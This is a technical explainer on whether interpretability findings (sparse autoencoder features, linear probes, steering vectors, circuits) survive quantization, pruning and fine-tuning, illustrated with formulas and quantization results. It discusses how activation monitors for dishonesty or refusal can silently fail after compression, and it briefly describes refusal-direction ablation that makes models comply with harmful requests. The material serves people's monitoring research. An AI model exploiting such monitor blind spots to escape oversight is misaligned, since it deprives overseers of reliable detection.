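# Do Interpretability Findings Hold for the Compressed Model That Is Deployed?

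## Interpretability tools and the changes made to a model before deployment

A large language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. As it processes text, it computes more numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations mean and which parts of the network produce which behaviour. They usually study a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that stores each weight in 16 bits, but the copy deployed to users is often different.

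In a typical case, a safety team studies a 16-bit checkpoint for some months, finds a pattern of activations that accompanies dishonest answers, and builds a detector for it. The engineers who run the service then store most of the weights in 4 bits each so that the model needs fewer chips, and a product team trains it further on customer-support conversations. The detector now runs on a model that the safety team never studied. Below, *reference model* means the checkpoint that the researchers studied, and *served model* means the version that answers users.

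People who compress models rarely check whether findings about the reference model hold for the served model. Duan (2026) notes in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* that they typically accept a compressed copy if its benchmark accuracy or its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text; lower is better) stays close to the original's. Neither number describes the model's internals. Most experiments that examine the internals come from 2025 and 2026 preprints and use open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

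### The residual stream and the tools built on it

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that turns up in several of the experiments, that vector has 2,304 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks *add* their output to what is already there. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write this for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

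$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The running sum $x$ is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token. Each block only adds to the sum, so an error in the output of layer 3 enters the sum, which every later layer takes as input. Changing the weights can therefore affect interpretability tools that don't use the weights directly.

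A single entry of $x$ seldom means anything on its own, and models appear to represent far more concepts than $x$ has entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to unpick the mixture. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the standard form. An encoder maps $x$ to a much longer vector $h$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from it:

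$$h = \sigma(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$. The squared error keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty with weight $\lambda$ pushes most entries of $h$ to zero. Each activation then becomes a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A feature is one entry of that dictionary, together with its activation on each token. The SAE that Duan uses for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "legal language".

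The function $\sigma$ decides when a feature counts as active. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The public Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_j$. With $z = W_E x + b_E$,

$$h_j = z_j \ \text{ if } z_j > \theta_j, \qquad h_j = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2.0 and $z_j$ is 2.1 on some token, so its activation is 2.1. If a change to the model's weights lowers $z_j$ to 1.9, the activation drops to zero rather than 1.9. This is one way rounding can damage features.

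A linear probe is simpler. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples (honest and dishonest answers, say) and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. When a probe like this watches a model in use, raising an alarm whenever $p$ passes some cutoff, it is an activation monitor. If compression changes the activation from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the score inside the exponent moves by exactly $w\cdot\delta$. A large disturbance at right angles to $w$ does nothing to the probe, and a small one along $w$ can push many cases across the cutoff.

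SAEs and probes leave the model's behaviour alone. A steering vector changes it. The best-studied example concerns refusal. Chhabra and Khalili, who follow a method from Arditi and colleagues (2024), run a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They do this at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction, and each combination gives a candidate vector $r$. They then test the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and keep the one that works best in both of two interventions. Activation addition, $x' = x + r$, should make the model refuse harmless requests. Directional ablation, $x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}\cdot x)$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one, removes the part of $x$ that lies along $r$ and should make the model comply with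 harmful requests.

A circuit is a different sort of finding. It is a claim that a small set of components (attention heads, MLPs or SAE features) and the connections between them carry out a particular task. A well-known one lies in GPT-2 small, and completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit $C$, researchers choose a task score $m$, here the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". They replace the output of every component outside $C$ with an average value and see how much of the full model's score survives:

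$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component replaced. A value near 1 means that the circuit does about as well on its own as the whole network. The ratio holds for the weights on which someone measured it, and a circuit has no fitted parameters that one could simply carry over to new weights and rerun.

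### Rounding the weights

Quantization means storing weights, and sometimes activations, with fewer bits. The simplest method is round-to-nearest (RTN). For a format with $b$ bits the largest level is $q_{\max} = 2^{b-1}-1$, which is 7 for the 4-bit integer format INT4 and 127 for INT8. Duan applies RTN to each output channel (one row of weights, in effect) like this:

$$s = \frac{\max|W|}{q_{\max}}, \qquad \widehat{W} = s\cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(W/s),\ -2^{b-1},\ q_{\max}\big).$$

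The largest weight in the row sets the step size $s$, and every weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of $s$. Here is a row of four weights.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.82 | -0.31 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| INT4 level | 7 | -3 | 0 | 0 |
| Value after INT4 | 0.82 | -0.351 | 0 | 0 |
| INT8 level | 127 | -48 | 8 | 1 |
| Value after INT8 | 0.82 | -0.310 | 0.052 | 0.006 |

At INT4 the step is 0.82/7, or about 0.117, so any weight with a magnitude less than half of that rounds to zero. This happens to two of the four weights, and a third weight is off by 13%. At INT8 the step is about 0.0065, and the row is almost unchanged.

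At INT4, 0.05 rounds to zero because the largest weight, 0.82, makes the step too large. Without it, -0.31 would be the largest weight in magnitude, the step would shrink to 0.044, and 0.05 would round to 0.044. Practical 4-bit schemes therefore give each small group of weights, often 32 or 128, its own scale, so that one large weight reduces precision only within its group.

Duan writes the rounded values back into ordinary floating-point numbers before running the model, a method usually called simulated quantization. It reproduces the rounding error but doesn't reduce memory traffic, as *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) notes for a related 4-bit format. The missing savings don't affect a study of features, where the rounding error is what matters.

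RTN uses only the weights, while GPTQ and AWQ also use a small sample of text, called calibration data. GPTQ rounds a weight matrix column by column, adjusting the remaining columns after each one to keep the layer's output on the calibration text close to the original. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) finds the input channels that carry large activations, scales up the weights on those channels before rounding so that they lose less precision, and scales the inputs down to match. NF4 needs no calibration text. It spaces its 16 levels unevenly, closer together near zero, because trained weights roughly follow a normal distribution. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, load their 4-bit models in NF4 with a common setting that also quantizes the scaling factors, and run the arithmetic in 16 bits.

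GPTQ, AWQ and NF4 normally leave the activations in 16-bit precision. W8A8 does not: the name stands for 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and the hardware multiplies the two directly. LLM.int8() also multiplies in 8 bits, except that it picks out the few activation dimensions with unusually large values and handles those in 16 bits. (Chhabra and Khalili class it as weight-only quantization, which overlooks the rounding of the activations.)

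GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program people use to run models on their own machines. It is not a rounding method, and a GGUF file can hold weights in any of a range of quantization formats, including the common Q4_K. *QATFactory* (2026) describes Q4_K as dividing each super-block of 256 weights into eight sub-blocks of 32. Each sub-block has its own scale and offset, which are also quantized, and the total comes to about 4.5 bits per weight. An RTN copy, an AWQ copy and a Q4_K build of the same checkpoint are three different served models, so "the 4-bit version" of a model does not identify a specific set of weights.

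### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning sets some weights to exactly zero and leaves the others at full precision. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest. Wanda also takes account of how strongly each weight's input is active. Its score, in the notation of Gupte and colleagues, is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2,$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the size of input $j$ over a batch of calibration text. Within each row Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

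Pruning half of the row above by magnitude deletes 0.05 and 0.007, the same two weights that INT4 rounded to zero. If the third input is ten times as active as the others, the Wanda scores are proportional to 0.82, 0.31, 0.5 and 0.007, so Wanda keeps 0.05 and deletes -0.31 instead. The pruned model therefore depends partly on the calibration text. Chhabra and Khalili use this to make two different pruned models from one original, calibrating Wanda on general instructions for one and on harmful instructions that the model had refused for the other.

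Fine-tuning continues the training on new data and can move every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the cheap version. It freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds on:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$) is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An operator can keep $B$ and $A$ in a separate file and switch them on and off, which leaves the original weights available to inspect. Or the operator can merge them by computing $W'$ once and storing only the result.

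Merging an adapter into the model before quantizing can erase or magnify the changes made by fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning moves a weight from -0.31 to -0.30. At INT4, with a step of 0.117, both values round to level -3 and become -0.351, so the change is lost. At INT8, the values remain distinct, at -0.310 and -0.297. For other weights, a tiny update crosses a rounding boundary and becomes a full step. Keeping the adapter separate in 16 bits avoids both effects.

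QLoRA reverses the order by first quantizing the original model to NF4 and freezing it, then training a 16-bit LoRA adapter on top. The adapter therefore learns with the rounding errors present. Merging it into the original 16-bit weights afterwards produces a model slightly different from the one that was trained.

### What users are served

Low-precision serving appears to be common for the largest open models. Duan calls quantization "a standard path to deploying large language models at scale" but gives no figure. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models, and its recipe *Kimi K2 Thinking* runs that trillion-parameter model in INT4 on eight GPUs by default. *Kimi K3* (2026), a page from the hosting company Featherless, lists the much larger successor model at FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. For DeepSeek's V4 models, vLLM's documentation specifies FP8 for the attention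 and other linear layers of every checkpoint. These examples don't include closed models or show what share of all traffic is served at low precision.

Several of these models also depart from the usual order, in which a 16-bit original comes first and somebody compresses it later. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI post-trained both models with most of their weights already in a 4-bit format, MXFP4. These weights belong to the experts. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (4 out of 128 in the larger gpt-oss model). By the card's parameter counts, the MLP blocks hold 98% of that model's parameters. MXFP4 stores each weight as one of a small set of values between -6 and 6 and gives every block of 32 weights a shared 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25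 bits per weight. The larger model is about 65 GB as released and fits on a single 80 GB GPU. At 16 bits it would need about 234 GB (117 billion parameters at two bytes each).

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI does something similar with quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to the rounding error. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that applying this to the MoE components at INT4 roughly doubled generation speed, and all its benchmark results are at INT4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes extending the method to a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations from supervised fine-tuning onward. According to a passage from Moonshot AI's technical report, which users quote on the model's Hugging Face page under the heading "BF16 when?" (BF16 is a 16-bit format), the attention projections, the routers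 and some other parts stay in higher precision.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the mechanics in the most detail. The optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights, which serves only as its working copy. At every training step, the system rounds that copy to MXFP4, expands the result to FP8 for the computation, and passes the gradients back to the master copy as if no rounding had taken place. During reinforcement learning, the model generates text using the 4-bit weights directly, so that its behaviour in training matches its behaviour online.

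For models like these, a 16-bit checkpoint is usually derived from the quantized release. In a blog post on fine-tuning gpt-oss, NVIDIA describes converting the released MXFP4 weights to BF16, fine-tuning them, and then using quantization-aware training to return to 4 bits. The conversion to BF16 loses nothing because BF16 can represent every MXFP4 value exactly. An SAE trained on the converted copy of gpt-oss can therefore be applied to the 4-bit release without any mismatch from weight rounding. The mismatch returns once a developer fine-tunes in BF16 and rounds the weights again. A model with 8-bit activations, like Kimi K3, also differs from its 16-bit conversion even when the weights agree.

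Third parties also convert released models to other formats. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released a version of Kimi K3 in NVFP4, another 4-bit format with a different system of scales, and it has likewise converted the experts of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A user of "Kimi K3" may therefore be using either Moonshot AI's weights or NVIDIA's re-rounded ones. The format can also vary within one model family. vLLM's documentation lists MXFP4 experts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but FP8 experts for its base model, so a researcher who trains an SAE on the base model and applies it to the chat model faces differences in both training and precision.

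Sometimes researchers study the compressed model rather than the original. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of computation that models carry out across meaningless filler tokens, examined 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion) because those fit into the available GPU memory. Its findings remain unchecked on the full-precision originals.

This affects how widely the experimental results apply. Duan's experiments, which are fairly typical, use small models without experts and round the attention and MLP weights of every layer alike after training has ended. The large open models described here mostly confine 4-bit rounding to the experts and are trained to compensate for it. That should change the internals less than RTN at the same number of bits, though this is a guess based on how the methods work.

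## What it means for a finding to transfer

When researchers say that a finding transfers from the reference model to the served model, they may mean any of four things:

- A frozen tool, fitted on the reference model and then left alone, still reads the same signal.
- A refitted tool, fitted again on the served model, finds the same structure.
- Intervening on that structure still has the same effect.
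- The behaviour that the finding explained has not changed.

A toy model shows how some findings can transfer while others don't. Its activations have two entries. Harmful requests produce (2, 0), harmless requests produce (-2, 0), and the later layers refuse whenever the first entry is above zero. A probe that labels a request harmful when the first entry is positive is always correct. Adding the difference between the two means, (4, 0), makes the model refuse harmless requests, and setting the first entry to zero makes it comply with harmful ones. The table lists four ways new weights could change this model.

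| Change | Frozen probe | Refitted mean difference | Adding (4, 0) to a harmless request | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation: the signal moves to the second entry, and the later layers read it there | Scores 0 on everything | (0, 4) | No effect | Same |
| Shift: the first entry drops by 3 everywhere, and the later layers refuse above -3 | Flags nothing | (4, 0) | Refusal | Same |
| Disconnection: the weight that carries the first entry to the refusal decision rounds to zero | Works | (4, 0) | No effect | None |
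| Duplication: the second entry copies the first, and the model refuses when their sum is above zero | Works | (4, 4) | No refusal | Same |

After the rotation, users notice no difference, but the old probe and steering vector are useless. After the shift, harmful requests give (-1, 0), so the old probe never flags them, but steering works as before. Disconnection is the worrying case for safety, because the monitor still looks perfect when the model no longer refuses anything. Duplication makes the old interventions fail, because setting the first entry of (2, 2) to zero leaves a sum of 2, so the model still refuses.

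Milder versions of this occur in practice. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fine-tuned two small chat models on refusal data, among other things, and found that frozen probes for "refusal-compliance" stayed comparatively stable. This makes sense because the labels behind those probes separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that only look unsafe, and the activations can keep that distinction regardless of how the model has learned to respond.

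Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, extracted a new steering vector from each quantized model and found it close to the original model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.945. Yet one of those models, Mistral-7B in NF4, scored 36.5% on grade-school maths problems before any steering, down from 54.5% at 16 bits. A sentiment vector doesn't explain arithmetic, but an operator who compared the steered NF4 model with the unsteered 16-bit model would wrongly attribute the 18-point drop from quantization to steering.

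Their design also shows that "the same effect" is ambiguous. They searched each version for the steering strength that reached a chosen level of effect and compared the versions at those strengths, rather than applying one strength to all of them. A vector can pass that test and still need a different strength after quantization, which matters to anyone who has hard-coded the original strength.

### Drift, erasure and refitting

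An operator can test a frozen tool to find out whether the existing monitor can keep running, and a refitted one to find out whether the information is still readable. If only the refitted tool works, the representation has drifted, but if both fail, the change may have erased the information. In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, which suggests drift.

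Neither diagnosis is certain. A new linear probe can fail even when the signal hasn't been erased, because the signal is now nonlinear or there were too few labelled examples. The probe can also succeed on a signal the model doesn't use, as the disconnected toy model shows.

Between freezing and refitting lies a cheaper option, which Duan calls label-free realignment. Run both models on the same unlabelled prompts, fit a map $A$ that takes each served activation $h'$ back to its reference counterpart, and give $Ah'$ to the old probe. When $A$ is a matrix, the score is

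$$w\cdot(Ah') + b = (A^{\top}w)\cdot h' + b,$$

which is simply another linear probe on the served model, obtained without labels. It can correct drift. It can't restore erased information, and it requires someone to keep the reference model available.

Results from a refitted SAE are much harder to interpret than results from a refitted probe. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports a comparison of SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points. Two features counted as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched. So if a refitted SAE lacks a feature, the cause may be its random starting point rather than a change in the model.

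Borobia and colleagues report far higher match rates between original and lightly pruned models, and take the gap as evidence that their comparison measures the effects of pruning. But the comparison seems to use the same random seed on both sides, and this shared starting point could account for much of the agreement. A fairer baseline would vary the seed and the weights separately.

Whether two models have the same circuit depends on how "the same" is defined. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond: by function, by position in the network, by when they develop in training, by their relations to other components, and by the region of weight or activation space they occupy. In nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models, attention heads that attend to the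 previous token appeared at about the same point in training but often at different positions in the network.

Components are easier to match after compression than across separate training runs, because the served model inherits its heads from the reference model and a researcher can compare head 3 of layer 5 in both. But the head in that position can stop performing its original function. Trott considers function probably the only strictly necessary kind of correspondence, so a claim that a circuit transfers should include a test of what the circuit does in the served model.

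### The inference from one model to the other

People who rely on a finding after compression usually reason like this:

1. The finding holds on the reference model.
2. The served model is close to the reference model by some measure.
3. So the finding holds on the served model.

The conclusion follows only with the further premise that every model this close to the reference model shares the finding. Whether that premise is true depends on the measure of closeness.

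How close the weights are is a poor test of whether a finding transfers. In the SAE study, Duan rounded Gemma-2-2B to INT6. The new weight matrices had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals, but nearly half of the active features missed the survival cutoff.

Perplexity is a worse measure of how much compression changes a model because it scores each model separately, so two models can have the same perplexity while making different mistakes. In Duan's checks, INT7 rounding moved Gemma's output scores further from the original's than INT8 did (a mean squared change of 0.62 against 0.18), yet perplexity improved at INT7 and worsened slightly at INT8.

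A stricter comparison uses the whole probability distribution over next tokens. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *All or None* (2024) summarises earlier results showing that if two models have identical outputs and equally wide representations, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the activations and the output vectors span the whole space. The rotation in the toy model is one such map. So even identical outputs would support refitting a probe at the last layer, but not reusing the old one. The result does not cover the middle layers, where many probes and SAEs are applied.

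Near-agreement between two models' outputs guarantees even less about their activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their final activations. The models in the proof give token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is the output vector for that token. The proof constructs the second model from the first by shuffling which output vector belongs to which token, then moving each $f(x)$ so that it makes the same angle as before with the vector of its most likely token. Lengthening all the output vectors in both models makes them put nearly all their probability on the same token, and the divergence goes to zero, while the two sets of activations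 stay as different as they were.

The trick works because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, and the shuffle mostly affects those. Nielsen and colleagues then define a distance based on the variance of log-probabilities, which doesn't ignore unlikely tokens. If two models are within $\epsilon$ of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B the multiplier would be 4,608, so the outputs would have to agree extremely closely for the bound to be informative.

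This is a counterexample to a general rule, not a prediction about compression. Nielsen and colleagues built their pairs by hand or trained networks separately, whereas a quantized model starts from the reference model's own weights, and nobody expects rounding those weights to shuffle the output vectors.

Suppose a frozen probe raises an alarm when its score $s$ on an input is above zero. If compression changes the score by less than $|s|$, the probe's decision on that input stays the same. Checking this condition requires running the served model on the inputs that matter and applying the probe, which is already a direct test of transfer. The measures already available for a compressed model are very weak evidence that a finding transfers.

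Interventions must meet further conditions to transfer, because their effect also depends on the layers after the one where the tool reads. Borobia and colleagues tested whether features that keep their direction under pruning also matter more to the output. They removed single features and measured the change in next-token probabilities, which was within about 1% for the best-matched and worst-matched features. They concluded that how well a feature keeps its direction is separate from how much it affects the output. The result is weak evidence either way because, as they describe the procedure, it replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, that reconstruction misses 37% of the variance, so most of the measured change may come from the missing part, whichever feature they removed.

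### What a perturbation does to each tool

Let $h$ be the reference model's activation on some token (the $x$ of the earlier formulas) and $h + d$ the served model's activation on the same token. All of a frozen tool's errors come from the difference $d$.

The input to an SAE feature with encoder weights $w$ shifts by $w\cdot d$. If this shift is normally distributed across tokens with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, a feature whose input exceeds its threshold by 0.4 switches off when the shift falls below -0.4. That is 1.33 standard deviations below the mean and happens about 9% of the time.

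| Excess over the threshold | Chance that the feature switches off |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 9% |
| 1.0 | 0.04% |
| 5.0 | Practically zero |

Noise also activates features. Most features are inactive on most tokens, so more tokens may fall just below the threshold than just above it. Suppose 100 tokens exceed a feature's threshold by 0.4 and 500 fall short by 0.4. The feature becomes inactive on about 9 of the 100 and active on about 46 of the 500. About a third of the tokens on which it is now active are new, and a researcher who trusted its old label would misread them.

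To compare a feature's activity across many tokens, Duan uses the correlation between its activations in the two models. If the noise is independent of the signal, and $r$ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the signal's, then

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

Duan counts a feature as surviving if its correlation is above 0.9 and as damaged if it is below 0.5, and describes those in between as blurred. These cutoffs correspond to noise-to-signal ratios $r$ of about 0.48 and 1.73. A surviving feature can therefore contain noise nearly half as large as its signal, and a feature counts as damaged only once its noise is well above its signal. At a correlation of 0.7, signal and noise are about equal.

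The formula also suggests that features with weak signals are most at risk, though it strictly applies to the input before thresholding. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a feature whose signal has a standard deviation of 3 keeps a correlation of 0.995, while one whose signal is as small as the noise drops to 0.71. This fits Duan's finding that a feature's peak activation is the best single predictor of its survival.

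Steering vectors have an advantage here because they are differences between averages. We can split $d$ into three parts: a shift common to all prompts, a shift that differs between the two classes, and noise that varies from prompt to prompt. The common shift cancels in the subtraction. The noise is multiplied by $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts in each class, so with 128 prompts per class, noise of 0.3 in each entry falls to about 0.04. Adding prompts does not reduce the difference between the classes' shifts.

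A probe, by contrast, scores one activation at a time, so the common shift and the noise affect its score in full. A compressed model can therefore yield nearly the same steering vector as the original even when its individual features and probe scores have become unreliable.

People usually compare two vectors by their cosine. The lowest value in Bhandari and Wade's range, 0.945, corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees. At that angle, a steering vector of length 10 moves the activations 9.45 units along the original direction and 3.3 units perpendicular to it. Whether the perpendicular movement matters depends on how the later layers respond to it, which the cosine doesn't measure.

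The cosine also needs a baseline. Two random vectors with thousands of entries have a cosine near zero, so 0.945 looks impressive, but nobody doubted that the vectors were related. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, asks how well the method agrees with *itself*. Split the prompts in half, compute a vector from each half on one unchanged model, and the expected cosine is roughly

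$$\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\rho$ is the distance between the class means, in units of the standard deviation of a single entry within a class. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 1,536 dimensions, Varshney measured $\rho$ at about 61 in the layer where the classes lie furthest apart. With 256 prompts per class the expected cosine is 0.994, or 6 degrees. With 89 it is 0.982, or 11 degrees, on a model that nobody has compressed.

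This baseline isn't quite right for comparing two precisions, because researchers normally use the same prompts for both, so the two vectors share much of their sampling error. But the prompt-to-prompt part of $d$ adds error in the served model alone. Varshney therefore recommends splitting the prompts *within the served model* and checking whether the cosine with the original is clearly lower than the agreement between the splits. If it is, the direction has probably turned. Otherwise the estimate may just have become noisier.

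AUC can also hide a problem with a probe. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when every score shifts equally, even if many cases cross the alarm cutoff. In one of Varshney's simulations, such a shift left AUC unchanged while accuracy at the old cutoff fell from 73.5% to 55%. Choosing a new cutoff recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% when the signal had weakened relative to the noise. Plotting the served model's scores against the reference model's for the same inputs helps distinguish the two problems, because a pure shift moves the whole line up or down, while a weaker signal flattens it. These data are simulated, so they show what the measures can miss but not how often real quantization causes either problem.

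### Where the noise model breaks down

All these numbers are based on the assumption that $d$ is random noise with a fixed size, unrelated to the text or the signal. This assumption is convenient but often bad.

Rounding error is deterministic. In a single layer with input $u$, it equals $(\widehat{W}-W)u$, so the same input always produces the same error, and doubling the input doubles the error. *DecDEC* (2024), which describes a method for correcting the output of low-bit models, notes that large activations amplify even small errors in the weights they multiply. If strong activations come with large errors, the excess of 5 in the last row of the table above is less safe than it looks.

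The damage also varies with the text. *SPEAR* (2026) compares hidden states before and after 4-bit quantization on nine input sequences, for three Llama models and three methods (RTN, GPTQ and AWQ). The cosine similarity was more than 0.2 lower on the worst sequence than on the best at 25% to 66% of token positions, depending on the model and method. An average noise level measured on encyclopedia articles could therefore badly understate the noise on jailbreak attempts, the inputs on which a safety team most wants its monitor to work.

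The error is also spread unevenly over layers and tokens. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) reports that quantization error grows with depth in most of the modules examined, and that in a few layers extreme activations concentrate it in a small share of tokens. In one of Duan's checks, almost every feature of Pythia-70M survived INT6 at layer 2, but only 62% did at layer 4. When a few tokens carry much of the error, most tokens have less error than a normal distribution would suggest and a few have much more.

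The analysis also compares the two models on identical tokens. This is easy in an experiment, where both models are given the same text, but a deployed model generates its own. Once rounding changes one word of an answer, the two models are continuing different texts, so their activations differ because of the context as well as the error in the weights.

The change from fine-tuning can't usefully be treated as noise, because training moves the weights for a purpose and the resulting $d$ can point along the direction that a probe reads. In Duan's monitor study, the probes for personal information went stale most often, and two of the seven fine-tuning conditions had trained the models to handle text containing personal information differently.

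## Sparse autoencoder features after quantization

Duan's SAE study of June 2026 provides the most detailed measurements of how rounding affects individual features. It covers two open models, Pythia-70M and the roughly 30 times larger Gemma-2-2B. For each model, Duan used a public SAE trained on full-precision activations. The Pythia SAE has 32,768 features for layer 4, and the Gemma SAE has 16,384 for layer 12.

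Duan runs the reference model on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 dataset, passes its activations through the SAE, and records how active each feature is on each token. Duan then rounds the model's weights by RTN and repeats the measurement with the same tokens and the same frozen SAE, so any difference in a feature's activations comes from the rounding. A feature's score is the Pearson correlation between its two series of activations, over about 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma.

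The analysis includes only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the reference model, which leaves 5,688 features for Pythia (17% of the dictionary) and 7,144 for Gemma (44%). This filter matters for safety work because a feature for, say, instructions on making a weapon would rarely be active on Wikipedia articles, so it probably isn't in the sample.

The table uses the cutoffs from the previous section: a feature survives above 0.9, is damaged below 0.5, and is blurred in between.

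| Model | Format | Survived | Blurred | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | INT8 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% | +1.0% |
| | INT7 | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0% | +2.3% |
| | INT6 | 62.4% | 36.6% | 1.0% | +14.7% |
| | INT5 | 38.0% | 49.5% | 12.6% | +71.2% |
| | INT4 | 14.5% | 47.8% | 37.7% | +371.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | INT8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| | INT7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | -5.6% |
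| | INT6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| | INT5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| | INT4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Quantization mostly degrades features gradually. At INT6, nearly half of Gemma's features have dropped below 0.9, but none have dropped below 0.5. Damage becomes common only at INT5 and INT4.

The categories hide some of the noise, however. The formula in the previous section converts a correlation into a ratio of noise to signal, and applying it to the median feature gives this:

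| Noise-to-signal ratio of the median feature | INT8 | INT7 | INT6 | INT5 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.98 |

So even at INT8, where 99.1% of Gemma's features survive, a typical one has noise a quarter as large as its signal.

The ratio also grows differently in the two rows. Each bit removed roughly doubles the average error in the weights, and Pythia's ratio comes fairly close to doubling too. Gemma's ratio starts higher and grows by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5 at each of the first two steps. The thresholds in Gemma's SAE may explain this. When noise pushes a JumpReLU feature across its threshold $\theta_j$, the activation jumps by at least $\theta_j$, however small the push. Doubling the noise produces about twice as many jumps of about the same size, so the squared error doubles and the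 ratio grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The Pythia SAE uses ReLU, whose activations fall continuously to zero without jumps. If this is right, some of the loss at INT7 comes from the SAE's thresholds, and a probe that reads the same direction without a threshold would lose less.

### Predicting which features survive

Duan also asked whether the reference model alone is enough to predict which features survive at INT6. A logistic regression used four statistics for each feature: its rarity (the negative logarithm of how often it is active) and the logarithms of its mean activation, its peak activation, and the ratio of peak to mean. It reached a cross-validated AUC of 0.92 on Pythia and 0.97 on Gemma. The Gemma figure means that, given one feature that survived and one that didn't, the regression ranks the survivor higher 97% of the time.

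Peak activation is the best single predictor of whether a feature survives quantization. In Gemma, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. In Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%. Duan attributes this to signal strength, which is consistent with the noise model in the previous section. This explanation also fits the finding that magnitude pruning damages largely the same features.

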